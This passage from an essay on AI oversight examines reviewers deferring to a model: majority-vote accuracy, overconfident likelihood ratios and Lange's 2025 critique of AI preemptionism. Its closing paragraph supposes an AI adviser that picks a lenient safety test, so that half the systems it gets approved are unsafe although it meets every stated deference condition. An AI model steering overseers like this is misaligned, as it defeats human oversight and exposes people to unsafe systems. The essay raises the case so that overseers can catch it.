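Even an honest model can do harm if everyone relies on it. Suppose five reviewers independently judge whether a system is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 94% of the time. If all five instead defer to a model that is right 90% of the time, each reviewer becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, and all five reviewers are wrong together whenever the model is wrong.

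An overseer who hears the five verdicts can also badly misjudge their strength. If the reviewers are independent, five matching verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. If all five copied the model, the ratio is 9. The overseer can't tell from the verdicts alone which ratio applies. This is the same problem of shared evidence as in the inspectors' case, on a larger scale.

Independent judgment also helps people find a model's mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, they will disagree on 26 cases out of 100. Those 26 include eight of the model's ten errors, so investigating the disagreements would catch most of the errors, while a reviewer who defers to the model would catch none. If the traders in a prediction market all consulted one model, the price would likewise repeat the model's errors instead of revealing them.

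Reviewers can keep this benefit by recording their own judgment before they see the model's, as users would in the interface that Mikhaylova and colleagues propose. But each reviewer has an incentive to defer to the model, because deferring makes that reviewer more accurate, while most of the harm from losing an independent check falls on the others.

### When deference to AI is justified

Philosophers have debated whether an expert's opinion should replace your own reasons or be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some field. AI preemptionism is the view that the system's output should replace the user's reasons. Its main support is the track-record argument, which holds that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own reasons will tend to make you less accurate. The argument goes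 back to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski.

Lange thinks several standard objections to this view are even stronger for AI. The system may not have considered something the user knows, but people are more likely to assume it has because it is generally successful. If it also shapes what users read, they may never encounter signs that it is wrong. And if users replace their own reasons with an unexplained output, they have no reasons left to examine.

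The track-record argument fails as a general rule. A source can be more accurate than you overall and still lack your evidence, which is why the overseer with a union contact should move from a calibrated 60% to 82%. But that overseer knew the likelihood ratio of the contact's evidence and knew that the system didn't have it. The radiologists also had useful information of their own, but on average they gained nothing from combining it with the AI's. I think preemption is wrong as an account of what the evidence supports, but it can be a good policy for people who would otherwise combine the evidence badly.

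Lange defends a total evidence view, in which the output is one reason among others. This should keep users' skills from fading and gives them grounds for oversight based on accuracy as well as ethics. In practice, Lange's rule has the user withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The claim is outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
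- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. That makes the rule closer to preemption than its name suggests, since the user's own reasons don't ordinarily affect the result. The rule also treats belief as a choice between accepting and rejecting a claim, so it doesn't determine how far an overseer at 20% should move when one of the exceptions applies. The exception for disagreement is useful only while some reliable sources haven't deferred to the same system.

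Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure as one attraction of AI advice, but the company that supplies the system may be under that pressure. The adviser that chose the safety test could satisfy all four of Lange's conditions: it stays within its field, its reports are calibrated, no comparable source disagrees, and the overseer has no evidence of their own. Even so, half of the systems it gets approved are unsafe. To catch this, the overseer would also have to ask who chose the test and what a stricter one would have shown.
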